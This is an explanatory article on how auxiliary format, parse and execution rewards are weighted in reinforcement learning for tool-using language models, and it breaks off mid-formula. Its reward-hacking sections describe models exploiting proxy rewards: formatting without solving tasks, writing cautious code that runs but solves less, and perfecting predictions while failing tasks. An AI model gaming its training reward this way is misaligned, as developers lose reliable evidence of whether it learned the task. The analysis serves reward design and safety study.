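# Format and executability rewards in outcome-based reinforcement learning for tool use

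## Why training for tool use adds rewards beyond the right answer

On its own, a language model can draw only on what training left in its parameters. Tool use connects it to outside programs such as a search engine, a calculator or a Python interpreter. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result comes back as text for the model to read. Developers often teach this skill by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training then updates the parameters to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. In outcome-based training, the grade is called the outcome reward and depends on the final result, usually on whether the answer is right.

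Many training setups supplement the reward for a correct answer with smaller terms, called auxiliary rewards, for output in the required format, code that parses, code that runs, or calling a tool at all. A program can check any of these properties without knowing the answer to the task, so auxiliary rewards take little compute, and a rollout can receive them even if its answer is wrong.

### The training loop

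A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including the model's text, its tool calls and the tools' replies. *TORL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) uses a typical rollout loop for competition mathematics. A prompt tells the model to combine reasoning with programs and to put its final answer in a box. When the model finishes a block of code, the system pauses generation, and a parser extracts the latest block. The code runs in a sandbox, an interpreter isolated from the training system to keep a memory fault in the model's code from crashing the whole training run. Whatever the code printed is added to the text. If the code crashed, the last line of the error message is added instead, such as one saying that a variable is undefined, and the model can try to fix its program. Generation then resumes until the model gives a final answer, which a checker compares with the reference answer, assigning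 a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

Tool calls slow training. In the same experiments, an average training step took 118 seconds with no tool calls and 237 seconds when the model could make one call per response, so one call became the default limit.

Other setups change the notation and the number of turns. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) has the model write a tool's name and parameters as a structured record between special tags. *Tool-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) allows up to ten cycles of thought, code and observation, and the model ends the task by passing its answer to a function named final_answer. Both Zhang's group and Li's mask the tool's output during the training update because the model did not write it.

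### Why a reward for the answer alone is sparse

The experiments in this literature mostly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that samples several rollouts for the same task and scores each one against the others. The score of rollout i is its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r_i is the rollout's total reward. Suppose four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (This standard deviation averages the squared deviations over all four rollouts, as Qian and colleagues do. Dividing by three instead gives +1.5 and −0.5, and *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the loss functions for such training, notes that the estimate depends on the convention.) Training then raises the probability of what the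 model wrote in the first rollout and lowers it for the other three. Every word in a rollout shares the same advantage, so training reinforces a clumsy tool call in the successful attempt and discourages a good one in a failed attempt.

If all four rollouts fail, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0, every advantage is zero, and the task contributes nothing to the update. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this an all-fail group. A group in which every rollout succeeds also contributes nothing, but in that case the model already has the behaviour training is meant to produce.

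All-fail groups are common at the start of training because small models begin with low success rates. Zhang and colleagues measured a 10.3% success rate for an untrained Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web search and file reading. Hou and colleagues started from a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters that solved 11.2% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and 16.4% of the research questions in BrowseComp-Plus. That was after a cold start, meaning supervised training on example tool-use rollouts before reinforcement learning. (Some papers, including *ToolRL*, use "cold start" to mean reinforcement learning without this preparation.) Plain GRPO with an outcome reward raised the model's success rates modestly, to 15.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 20.2% on BrowseComp-Plus.

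A task gives a signal only when its group of rollouts contains both a success and a failure. If each of n rollouts succeeds independently with probability p, this happens with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, the probability is about 19% in groups of four. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 34% for groups of eight and 81% for groups of 32. The paper adds that the signal is uneven. A lone success among n rollouts has an advantage of √(n − 1), and each failure has −1/√(n − 1), so one lucky attempt dominates the group's update.

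An auxiliary reward can give GRPO a training signal when every rollout for a prompt is wrong. If one of four wrong rollouts contains code that runs and the other three do not, a small bonus for code that runs makes the rewards differ, and GRPO reinforces the rollout that earned it. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the strength of this reinforcement need not match the small size of the bonus. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026), a paper on a driving agent with tools, explicitly gives this as the motive for its bonus. It argues that an answer-only reward gives no gradient on prompts the model cannot yet answer, which are the prompts that tool use is supposed to help with.

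Sparse rewards can also be addressed without an auxiliary reward. Zhang and colleagues found that plain GRPO on unfiltered questions left their 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse on GAIA, at 9.09%. Training only on questions that the starting model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time raised the score to 16.36%. Pu and colleagues kept the hardest tasks and sampled more rollouts for each, rewarding only complete success. This raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score by more than 50 percentage points, to 86.9%, on the standard test split of AppWorld, a benchmark in which the model operates everyday applications by writing Python. They object that partial credit is an imperfect proxy for success and may reward progress on an approach that cannot complete the task. Sparsity is therefore a good reason to change the training, and an auxiliary reward is one option, attractive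 mainly because it takes far less compute than sampling several times as many rollouts.

### What the added terms are

*From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual total reward as the sum of the outcome reward, a weighted format term, and further terms that depend on the tool calls.

| Term | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
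| Format reward | Output with the required tags, fields or order | 1 if all required fields appear in the right order, otherwise 0 |
| Parse reward | Code or tool calls that are syntactically valid | 0.75 if three of four code blocks parse |
| Execution reward (or executability reward) | Code that runs without an error; some setups use a penalty for code that fails | 0.67 if two of the three parsed blocks run; or −0.5 for a response with code that fails |
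| Tool-use bonus | Calling a tool at all | A small positive reward for a wrong answer that came with at least one valid call |

The format example comes from *ToolRL*, the two fractions from *Tool-R1*, the penalty from *TORL* and the bonus from the driving agent. Some papers merge the categories. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims with visual tools, uses a single penalty for both malformed tool turns and execution failures.

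The checks get stricter from format to parsing to execution. For example, a program that divides by an undefined variable parses but crashes when run. However, none of the checks tests whether the answer is correct, so a program that just prints the number 7 passes the parsing and execution checks even when 7 is the wrong answer.

### The reasons for adding them

The most practical argument is that a call the parser cannot read never reaches the tool. The model then gets no search result or computed value, and it learns little about using tools from the rest of the rollout. The final answer must also be readable by the parser, and *ToolSciVer* justifies its format reward by the need to extract predictions reliably. In *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains agents in synthetic environments, a malformed call ends the rollout at once with a reward of −1. This discourages the error and saves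 the computation that the remaining turns would have used.

However, an outcome reward already penalizes bad form whenever it keeps the model from giving a correct, readable answer. Cui and colleagues rely on this: a rollout with no readable answer scores zero, so they see no need for a separate format term. The dispute is about timing, because the outcome reward can separate readable from unreadable output by itself only after some rollouts succeed. A model that already uses tools reliably may not need an extra reward for doing so either. *Spec-o3* (2026), a system for inspecting astronomical spectra, keeps output-format constraints in its reward but omits a tool-use bonus because its tool use was already reliable after the cold start.

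A related argument is that models learn to produce well-formed calls sooner than correct ones, so a format reward provides a useful signal early in training. Qian and colleagues describe the output format as the easier objective and report that the format reward typically rises sharply within the first 30 training steps. Later work on the same tool-calling task complicates this. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) weighted the two rewards equally and saw the opposite order. The correctness reward levelled off around steps 25 to 30, while the format reward stayed near zero until correctness had largely stopped improving. *RVPO* (2026) reports that, over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, format improved only from about step 25 under GRPO. It attributes this to the larger correctness reward, which overshadowed the format signal.

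The step numbers in the three papers are similar, but the papers differ on whether correctness came first, and the reward scales offer a plausible explanation. On this task the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so even with equal weights correctness has six times the range. Correctness here also means matching a reference tool call, with partial credit for the right tool name or parameters, which is easier to reach gradually than a right final answer. Learning format first is therefore at best a tendency, and the size of the rewards can reverse it.

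A third observation used to support execution rewards is that failing code goes together with wrong answers. Li and colleagues found higher code pass rates in correct responses than in incorrect ones, and they introduced their penalty for non-executable code because of this correlation. Part of the link is surely causal, since a crash deprives the model of a value it needed. But a hard problem can lead to both a tangled program and a wrong answer, and a model that understands a problem will tend both to write code that runs and to get the answer right. To the extent that difficulty or understanding explains the correlation, rewarding code that runs doesn't address the cause of wrong answers. The model can raise its pass rate by writing safer programs, or programs that do less, without getting more answers right.

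The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) says that in code generation, a problem related to tool use, rewards from running tests are often sparse. It accepts other signals to fill the gaps, but only if they stay aligned with the final test results.

### Reward hacking

An auxiliary reward that no longer matches its intended goal encourages reward hacking, in which a model obtains reward without serving that goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general mechanism. Developers cannot compute their true objective, so they train on a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually goes along with it. At first, higher proxy scores reflect better work, but strong optimization then pushes the model towards unusual outputs for which the proxy stops tracking the objective. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a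 measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The outcome reward is also a proxy, though a fairly close one, even when the answer can be checked. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that looks only at the final answer cannot tell a sound derivation from a lucky guess with invented reasoning. The auxiliary rewards are looser proxies, since they measure conditions that help a model reach a right answer but that it can meet without reaching one. For this reason, Qian and colleagues discussed giving correctness more weight than format, to guard against a model that exploits formatting without learning the task. Cui and colleagues similarly argue that rewards tied to tool calls can distort the objective and lead to too many calls or too few.

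The conflict is sharp in the driving agent's reward, which, as defined, ranks a wrong answer with a valid tool call above a right answer without one. The paper defends this ranking as a way to bootstrap tool use, because the model must first discover that the tool interface works. That is reasonable early in training, but the reward keeps giving a model that could answer unaided an incentive to make calls it does not need.

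A format or execution reward may help the model learn a form that leads to right answers, or the model may only learn to collect the reward. The reward rises in either case, so a rise cannot show which is happening. Even the total training reward can mislead. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, models that had supervised training first earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning but did worse on the test benchmarks. A better test is to compare accuracy on separate tasks after training with and without the format or execution reward.

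## How the auxiliary rewards are computed and what weight they get

Tool-R1, the agent that Zhang and colleagues train to answer questions by writing Python, has a reward simple enough to work through by hand. It adds three terms:

R = R_answer + 0.3 × R_parse + 0.3 × R_exec

R_answer is the outcome reward. The questions are open-ended, so a right answer may not match the reference word for word. Zhang's group therefore uses another language model, a Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, as the judge. It compares the answer with the reference for accuracy, completeness, relevance and precision, then labels it "Correct" (1), "Partially Correct" (0.5) or "Wrong" (0).

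The other two terms are fractions over the code blocks in the rollout:

R_parse = blocks that parse / all blocks

R_exec = blocks that run without an error / blocks that parse

Suppose a rollout contains five code blocks. Four parse, three of those four run, and the judge rates the answer partially correct. Then R_parse is 4/5 = 0.8 and R_exec is 3/4 = 0.75, so R = 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.225 = 0.965, out of a possible 1.6. Almost half of this reward comes from the auxiliary terms.

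R_exec divides by the number of blocks that parse, so a syntax error is not counted twice. If one block in five is faulty, the two terms together give 0.54 whether the fault is a syntax error (0.24 + 0.3) or a crash (0.3 + 0.24). In the worked example, replacing the block that crashes with one that does not parse would raise the reward from 0.965 to 0.98. A block must parse before it can run, so one would expect a crash to score higher than a syntax error.

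Because both terms are fractions, one trivial block that runs earns the full 0.6, the same as ten useful blocks that all run. A failed block lowers the reward slightly even if the model recovers. For example, if a search fails and the model repairs it and then submits the right answer, two of its three blocks run and it loses 0.1.

R_parse is undefined (0/0) if the model writes no code, and R_exec is undefined if none of its code blocks parse. Zhang and colleagues give no rule for either case. Counting an undefined fraction as 0 is the natural choice, because an empty rollout would earn 0.6 if both counted as 1. The omission matters less in Tool-R1 than it would elsewhere, because the model submits its answer by calling a function in code, so a rollout without code has no answer to grade. In a system that also accepts plain-text answers, counting undefined fractions as 0 would give a correct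 answer reached without tools a reward of 1, and the same answer with one unnecessary line of working code a reward of 1.6.

Submitting the answer through code also prevents the auxiliary terms from giving a worse answer a higher total reward than a better one. Any rollout with an answer has at least one block that ran, if the submitting block counts like the others. With at most ten steps and one block per step, the two terms then add at least 0.19, which happens when three of ten blocks parse and one runs. A partially correct answer receives between 0.69 and 1.1, above a wrong answer's maximum of 0.6 and below a correct answer's minimum of 1.19.

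### Choices in the design of a term

A check on several steps can give a fraction, as in Tool-R1, or be all-or-nothing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolOmni*, chose all-or-nothing format checks for an agent that works with a library of more than 16,000 programming interfaces. The agent first searches the library and settles on a set of tools, then calls them to answer the request. Each phase has its own reward:

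R_retrieval = 0.2 × format + 0.8 × recall × conversion

R_execution = 0.2 × format + 0.8 × answer

The format term is 1 if the phase's output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. Recall is the share of the required tools that the searches found, and conversion is the share of those tools that the model kept in its final set. If a request needs four tools and the model finds three but keeps two, recall is 0.75, conversion is 0.67 and their product is 0.5. With valid format, the retrieval reward is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. A judge model sets the answer term to 1 if the agent called the required tools and answered correctly, and to 0 otherwise.

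All-or-nothing checks become harder to pass as rollouts get longer. If a model gets the structure of each turn right 95% of the time, independently of the other turns, a six-turn rollout passes only 74% of the time. A reward equal to the fraction of correctly structured turns would average 0.95. It would also distinguish a rollout with one error from a rollout with five, which gives the training method more reward differences to learn from. The all-or-nothing check makes more sense where a single malformed call ruins the whole attempt.

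The auxiliary reward can be a bonus for success or a penalty for failure. Under GRPO the two are often equivalent, because adding the same constant to every reward in a group doesn't change the deviations from the mean or the standard deviation. If every rollout contains code, a +0.5 bonus for code that runs produces the same advantages as a −0.5 penalty for code that crashes.

A bonus for working code and a penalty for code that crashes have different effects once some rollouts contain no code. Take three wrong rollouts: one without code, one with code that runs and one with code that crashes. A bonus gives them 0, 0.5 and 0, so training favours the rollout with working code and encourages tool use. A penalty, which Li and colleagues use, gives them 0, 0 and −0.5. This discourages code that crashes but does not encourage tool use, because a rollout without code scores the same as one with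 working code.

Per-step rewards raise the question of whether they accumulate. Feng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEARL*, train an agent that plans a task, writes small tools for the parts of it and stores them for reuse. The outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On top of this, the agent can earn rewards at each step:

- a planning reward if the plan parses into a complete sequence of subtasks
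- a tool-creation reward if a new tool has the format needed to register it
- an execution reward if a tool call runs and returns a valid output
- a format reward if the step has the required structure

The reward for the whole rollout is the outcome reward plus the sum of the step rewards, which grows with the number of steps. The paper does not state the size of the step rewards, but suppose that a well-formed step and a successful call were each worth 0.1. A rollout with one call and then an answer would earn 0.3 in step rewards. A rollout with five calls and then an answer, which reaches the six-turn limit, would earn 1.1, more than the reward for a correct answer. Tool-R1 avoids this growth by averaging over steps.

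SEARL also uses the step rewards a second time in the training signal. It compares whole rollouts, as plain GRPO does, and separately compares actions that used the same tool, scoring each action by the rewards collected from that step onwards. The paper also mentions strict penalties for redundant calls and failed attempts to create a tool, which kept the training reward mostly below zero, but its reward formulas do not include these penalties.

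Finally, a check can look at the content of a step or only at its presence. SEARL's planning reward, for instance, requires a plan that parses, but the plan may be a bad one. An even looser check appears in Visual-ARFT, a method by Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Agentic Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, for models that answer questions about images. In its coding task the images come rotated, blurred or badly exposed, and the model can write code to repair them. Each output earns 1 for valid tags plus a second term that depends on what the output contains:

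- for a final answer, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1
- for a search query, its similarity in meaning to a reference query
- for a code block, 1, whatever the code is

The search term depends on content, but the code term does not. Liu and colleagues explain that in preliminary experiments, strict rewards for correct code made the model settle on a few fixed solutions and generalize worse to other images. That is a fair reason not to compare code with a reference program, since many different programs can straighten a picture. It is a weaker reason not to check that the code runs, since any working program would pass. *Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repeats the formula and tests a reward for successful execution as a separate variant, so the standard reward evidently requires only that a code block be present, even though the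 original paper speaks of "executable code blocks".

In *Visual-RFT++*, a rollout with three model responses becomes three training samples, each containing the conversation up to and including one response. The reward covers only that response, so extra code blocks cannot build up a large total over several turns the way they might in SEARL. But with valid tags, a response with a code block always earns the maximum of 2, while a final answer earns 2 only if its words fully match the reference. Writing code therefore never earns less than answering at a turn where the model could do either.

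### Origins in code generation and reasoning

Rewards for code that compiles and runs are older than their use in training language models to call tools. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, trained a model to write programs for problems that came with unit tests, which are pairs of inputs and expected outputs. Each program received a single score for how far it got:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
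| The program does not compile | −1.0 |
| It compiles but crashes when run on the tests | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| It passes all tests | +1.0 |

The reward rises by 0.7 from a compile error to a program that runs but gives a wrong result, and by another 1.3 from there to a correct program. Unlike in Tool-R1, a crash always scores better than a syntax error, and a program that fails its tests can never outscore one that passes. Le's group also trained a second model to predict which of the four results a program would get. Its predictions gave the first model feedback on individual parts of a program, whereas the test result gives only one number for the whole program.

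The scale does not carry over directly to tool use. In *CodeRL* the program is the answer, and it must compile before it can run and run before it can pass the tests. A tool-using model may write several programs before it answers, and the answer can be right even if one of them crashed, or wrong even if they all ran. Designers therefore score the code and the answer separately and add the scores, so they have to decide how much weight to give each.

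Le and colleagues say they chose their four reward values heuristically. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reuses them unchanged, but for data without tests it gives +1 if the program compiles and −1 if it does not. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024) also uses the four values and cites earlier papers for them. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* groups *CodeRL* with two later systems, B-Coder and RLEF, that also reward functional correctness and differ mainly in how they optimize the model.

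The format reward also comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek used a template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model received an accuracy reward, determined by checking a boxed answer to a mathematics problem or running code against test cases, and a format reward for putting its reasoning inside the tags. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight.

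DeepSeek's R1-Zero had no tools to call. Its format reward was for putting the reasoning inside tags, and the stated purpose was to set the reasoning apart clearly so that people could interpret and analyse it. In tool use, tags also show the software which part of the output is a call to run. Liu's group kept DeepSeek's tags for reasoning and added tags for searches and code.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a second auxiliary reward that is less often copied. R1-Zero's reasoning tended to mix English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added the share of words in the intended language to the reward when training the final R1 model. In an ablation, this slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result more readable. Readability is a legitimate reason to add an auxiliary reward, but in tool use, designers usually add one because they expect it to improve the final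 answers.

### How large the terms are

A coefficient such as 0.3 is hard to interpret unless the reader also knows the range of the outcome reward. It is more useful to divide the range of the auxiliary terms' combined contribution by the range of the outcome reward. In Tool-R1, the auxiliary terms span 0.6 and the outcome reward spans 1, so the ratio is 0.6.

Comparing ranges can also reveal a change in weighting that the coefficients hide. *ToolSample* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from Qian and colleagues' ranges of 1 for format and 6 for correctness, and changes the proportions during training. In the first stage, format is worth up to 2.5 and correctness up to 1.5. Once recent rewards show that the model has learned the format, the format term runs from −1 to 0.5 and the correctness term from 0 to 3.5. The paper describes this as halving the format weight and adding a penalty.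 The reward for good format does fall from the original 1 to 0.5, but the difference between good and bad format grows from 1 to 1.5, and only differences matter under GRPO. The correctness range also shrinks from 6 to 3.5. Format therefore has more than twice its original weight relative to correctness in the later stages, even though those stages are meant to reduce its weight.

| Design | Auxiliary range | Outcome range | Ratio |
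|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolRL* (2025) | 1 (format) | 6 | 0.17 |
| *TORL* (2025) | 0.5 (penalty for failing code) | 2 | 0.25 |
| *ToolOmni* (2026), each phase | 0.2 (format) | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| *ToolSample* (2025), later stages | 1.5 (format) | 3.5 | 0.43 |
| Tool-R1 (2025) | 0.6 (parsing and execution) | 1 | 0.60 |
| Visual-ARFT (2025) and *Visual-RFT++* (2026), answer turns | 1 (format) | 1 | 1.00 |
| *ToolSample* (2025), first stage | 2.5 (format) | 1.5 | 1.67 |
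| *SEARL* (2026) | Not stated | 1 | Unknown |

ToolOmni's retrieval phase produces no final answer, so its "outcome" is the quality of the tool set. The code turns of Visual-ARFT and Visual-RFT++ do not fit in the table because they have no outcome term.

The ratios differ by a factor of ten. When the outcome is either right or wrong, a ratio below 1 means that a right answer with the worst auxiliary score still earns more than a wrong answer with the best. With a ratio above 1, the wrong answer can earn more. In the first stage of *ToolSample*, a well-formatted response with an entirely wrong call earns 2.5, while a perfect call in a badly formatted response earns 1.5. This can happen, as in He and colleagues' runs, because the correctness check on this task does not depend on the format check.

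When correctness is graded, even a format reward that is small relative to the correctness reward can give a less correct response the higher total. Under Qian and colleagues' reward, a format point outweighs any difference in correctness smaller than 1 on the six-point scale, such as a modest improvement in a call's parameters.

The ratio can misstate how strongly the auxiliary rewards affect training. It overstates their effect in Tool-R1, where every rollout that submits an answer gets at least 0.19 from the auxiliary terms, so those terms vary by at most 0.41 among such rollouts. In Visual-ARFT, the ratio is too low because the answer score applies only to text inside answer tags. A response without the tags loses both the format point and the credit for its answer, so bad format can lower the reward by 2 rather than 1.

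### Why these weights

Most authors simply set their weights. Zhang and colleagues set both coefficients to 0.3 and give no reason. Their ablation introduces the parse and execution rewards at the same time and only at that setting, so it cannot show whether 0.1 or 1 would have worked better, or whether both rewards are needed. DeepSeek does not explain its equal weights. *SEARL* omits its step values, so readers cannot judge the balance between its rewards from the paper.

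Feng, Wang and colleagues justify the order of their stages with the observation that models learn the format first, then tool names and parameter names together, and parameter values last. This supports shifting the emphasis during training, but it does not explain the multipliers, such as 2.5 for format at the start.

Huang and colleagues tried format weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and measured the share of solvable requests that the agent completed. The share peaked at 44.3% with a weight of 0.4 and fell to 41.0% at 0.6 and 38.5% at 0.8. They conclude that too much weight on format trains the model to produce valid syntax at the expense of solving the problem. The decline at high weights fits that explanation, but the test does not support their choice of 0.2 for the full system, since 0.4 did better. In another ablation, the full system reaches 52.5%, which is higher than any result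 in this test, so the two experiments must have differed in some other respect.

*Visual-RFT++* contains a similar test, but only for object detection, in which the model draws boxes around objects in an image and calls no tools. The reward adds three terms, for the position of the boxes, the model's confidence in them and the format. With equal weights, the model scored 47.4 on the standard accuracy measure for detection. The score fell to 45.7 when the weight of the format term was halved, to 45.0 for the confidence term and to 44.0 for the position term. The format term therefore seems to help, but to matter least of the three. The paper reports no such test of the balance between format, code and answer in its tool-use tasks.

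## How a small weight becomes a strong training signal

A small weight limits how much an auxiliary term can add to one rollout's reward, but it limits the term's effect on training less, because GRPO uses the reward differences within a group and rescales them. A designer therefore has to check whether the auxiliary terms can give a worse result a higher total reward than a better one, and how large the terms become after rescaling.

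### The margin test

Auxiliary terms cannot reverse the ranking of two outcomes if the sum of those terms varies by less than the smallest gap between outcome scores. If that gap is g and the sum varies by at most a, the rollout with the better outcome leads by at least g − a, which is positive when a is smaller than g.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the gap is the whole range of the outcome reward. Graded answers make the test stricter, because the relevant gap is between neighbouring grades. The judge in Tool-R1, the Python-writing agent of Zhang and colleagues, awards 0, 0.5 or 1, so the smallest gap is 0.5. The parse and execution rewards can add 0.6, more than this gap, so Tool-R1 fails the test. By the formula alone, a wrong answer with flawless code (0.6) would score higher than a partially correct answer without working code (0.5), and a partially correct answer with flawless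 code (1.1) would score higher than a correct answer without working code (1.0).

The ranking survives because the model submits its answer by running code. If the submitting block counts like the others, this guarantees every answered rollout of up to ten blocks at least 0.19 in auxiliary reward, enough to keep the grades in order. The protection depends on the step limit as well as on the way answers arrive. When P of N blocks parse and only the submitting block runs, the auxiliary reward is

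0.3 × (P/N + 1/P)

Its floor is roughly 0.6/√N, which must stay above 0.1, the amount by which Tool-R1 fails the margin test, and does so up to 35 steps. At 36 steps, a correct answer with six parsed blocks, only one of which ran, would tie with a partially correct answer whose code was flawless. With more steps, the partially correct answer could score higher. If the system also accepted answers in plain text, the floor would fall to zero at any length. Lowering both coefficients from 0.3 to 0.2 would pass the test without relying on either assumption.

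A reward that passes the test scores every correct rollout above every wrong one, but training can still favour a kind of program that solves fewer tasks. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and running without a crash adds 0.3, which passes easily. An ambitious kind of program solves 30% of the tasks and crashes on the rest, so its average reward is 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39. A cautious kind always runs but solves only 15%, so its average is 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45. Training that maximizes the average reward will therefore favour the cautious kind.

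### Why normalization cancels the weight

In a group of four rollouts with wrong answers, Tool-R1's reward would give 0.6 to each of three with clean code and 0.3 to a fourth whose code blocks all parse but fail to run. The mean is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.130, so the three clean rollouts each get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. Three right answers and one wrong answer, scored 1, 1, 1 and 0, would produce the same advantages. GRPO therefore pushes the model away from the crashing code as hard as it would push it away from the only wrong answer in that second group.

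Dividing both coefficients by 100 barely weakens the training signal. The rewards become 0.006 and 0.003, but the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes a slight difference. With a constant of 0.0001, the value in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), the advantages become +0.54 and −1.61, about 7% smaller than before the 99% cut in weight.

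The weight works as intended only in groups where the outcomes differ:

| Group of four | Advantages with coefficients of 0.3 | Advantages with coefficients of 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong, one with code that never runs | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| One right, three wrong, one of the wrong ones with code that never runs | +1.68, −0.36, −0.36, −0.97 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
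| All right, one with a crash along the way | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

The table leaves out the small constant. In the last row, GRPO discourages a correct rollout at full strength, even if its only flaw was a failed search that the model then corrected.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation directly on agents that do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. The reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure. Wang also asked the agent to predict features of its next observation and added a reward of at most 0.1 per step for improvements in accuracy. At the end of training, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters succeeded on 49.5% of tasks without the added reward and 1% with it. With the added reward, the agent's predictions had become perfect, and its episodes ran to the 50-step limit without completing the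 task. Weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 all led to a final success rate of 0% or 1%.

When Wang subtracted the group mean but no longer divided by the standard deviation, success recovered to 51.6%. A control run with the same change but no prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the prediction reward made little difference in that setting.

The result supports the algebra, but it is not a reason to expect a format reward to ruin a model in the same way. Wang's software normalized up to 200 individual steps per group, and in a group that large one step can receive an advantage of about 14. The measured values were between 5 and 9, whereas normalizing over four whole rollouts cannot produce an advantage above 1.73. Every run, including the healthy baselines, also had a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which is the closest thing in the experiment to a parse reward. The penalty went through the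 same normalization, and no baseline collapsed. Amplification makes a small term strong, but the harm seems to depend on whether the easiest way to earn the term leads away from the task, and avoiding invalid actions rarely does.

Another remedy is to remove groups in which every rollout fails. Wang tried this with the prediction reward and the usual normalization. It prevented the collapse, but the final success rate was 39.6%, about ten points below the baseline. The filter discarded 23% to 77% of the samples at each step, which may explain part of the shortfall.

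Tool-R1 filters questions before training, which wastes less, and keeps only those the model initially solves between 20% and 80% of the time. If a model solves a question 20% of the time, all the rollouts in one of Tool-R1's groups of 16 will fail only 2.8% of the time, compared with 44% for a question it solves 5% of the time. Tool-R1 also applies the 20% to 80% range to stored rollouts during training, to catch questions that have become too easy or were harder than the initial test indicated.

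In Tool-R1, the auxiliary terms act mostly in mixed groups, where a coefficient of 0.3 has roughly the expected effect. But the filter also removes the groups in which an auxiliary reward was supposed to supply the missing signal. The parse and execution terms can then only separate rollouts that parse and run cleanly from those that don't, among rollouts with the same outcome.

### When every rollout earns the term

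When every rollout in a group earns the format reward, the reward adds the same amount to each score. It therefore cancels out of the advantage and has no effect on the update, whatever its weight.

The format reward tends to saturate because the same template applies to every task. Once the model has learned to open and close the right tags, they are no harder to produce for a harder question. The executability reward saturates less readily because each task needs a new program, and longer programs have more places to fail. Some errors come from sensible exploration, such as trying to open a file in one format before trying another. Others are outside the model's control, as when a website is down or a search service refuses a request.

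The format and execution rewards can differ greatly in how often they still affect training. If 99% of rollouts have correct format, only about 4% of groups of four contain both a success and a failure on format. If 80% of rollouts run without an error, 59% of groups contain both a rollout that runs and one that fails. An execution reward can therefore keep shaping the model long after the format reward has largely stopped having an effect.

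A saturated format reward can become active again. When one rollout in a group breaks the format and the outcomes are tied, that rollout receives the full advantage of −1.73 in a group of four, or −3.87 in a group of 16. A nearly saturated format reward therefore has no effect most of the time but strongly penalizes occasional violations, which makes it a reasonable guard against relapse.

Wang's experiments fit this account. When one run rewarded the agent for the confidence it reported, that reward saturated, and the success rate ended at 49.5%, the same as without it. The prediction reward that caused the collapse, however, kept varying between steps while the agent was failing its tasks. Wang concludes that the danger of an added signal depends less on its size than on whether it keeps varying when the outcomes do not.

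Persistent variation also includes noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's estimate of the update for a task, and the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. With an execution reward, a search could time out by chance in one of four failed rollouts. If nothing else separates the four, GRPO trains the model against whatever it wrote in the rollout that timed out.

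### What shaping theory guarantees

In reinforcement learning, adding extra reward to guide a learner is called *reward shaping*. Researchers knew its hazards long before anyone trained language models this way. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

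Klassen illustrates the problem with a small example. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and a step toward the goal adds an extra 3. A step forward therefore yields +2 and a step back −1, so an agent can gain 1 per round trip indefinitely by going back and forth. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because the round trip then yields 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the extra reward.

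Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. A designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might express how close the state is to the goal. Moving from s to the next state s′ then earns the extra reward

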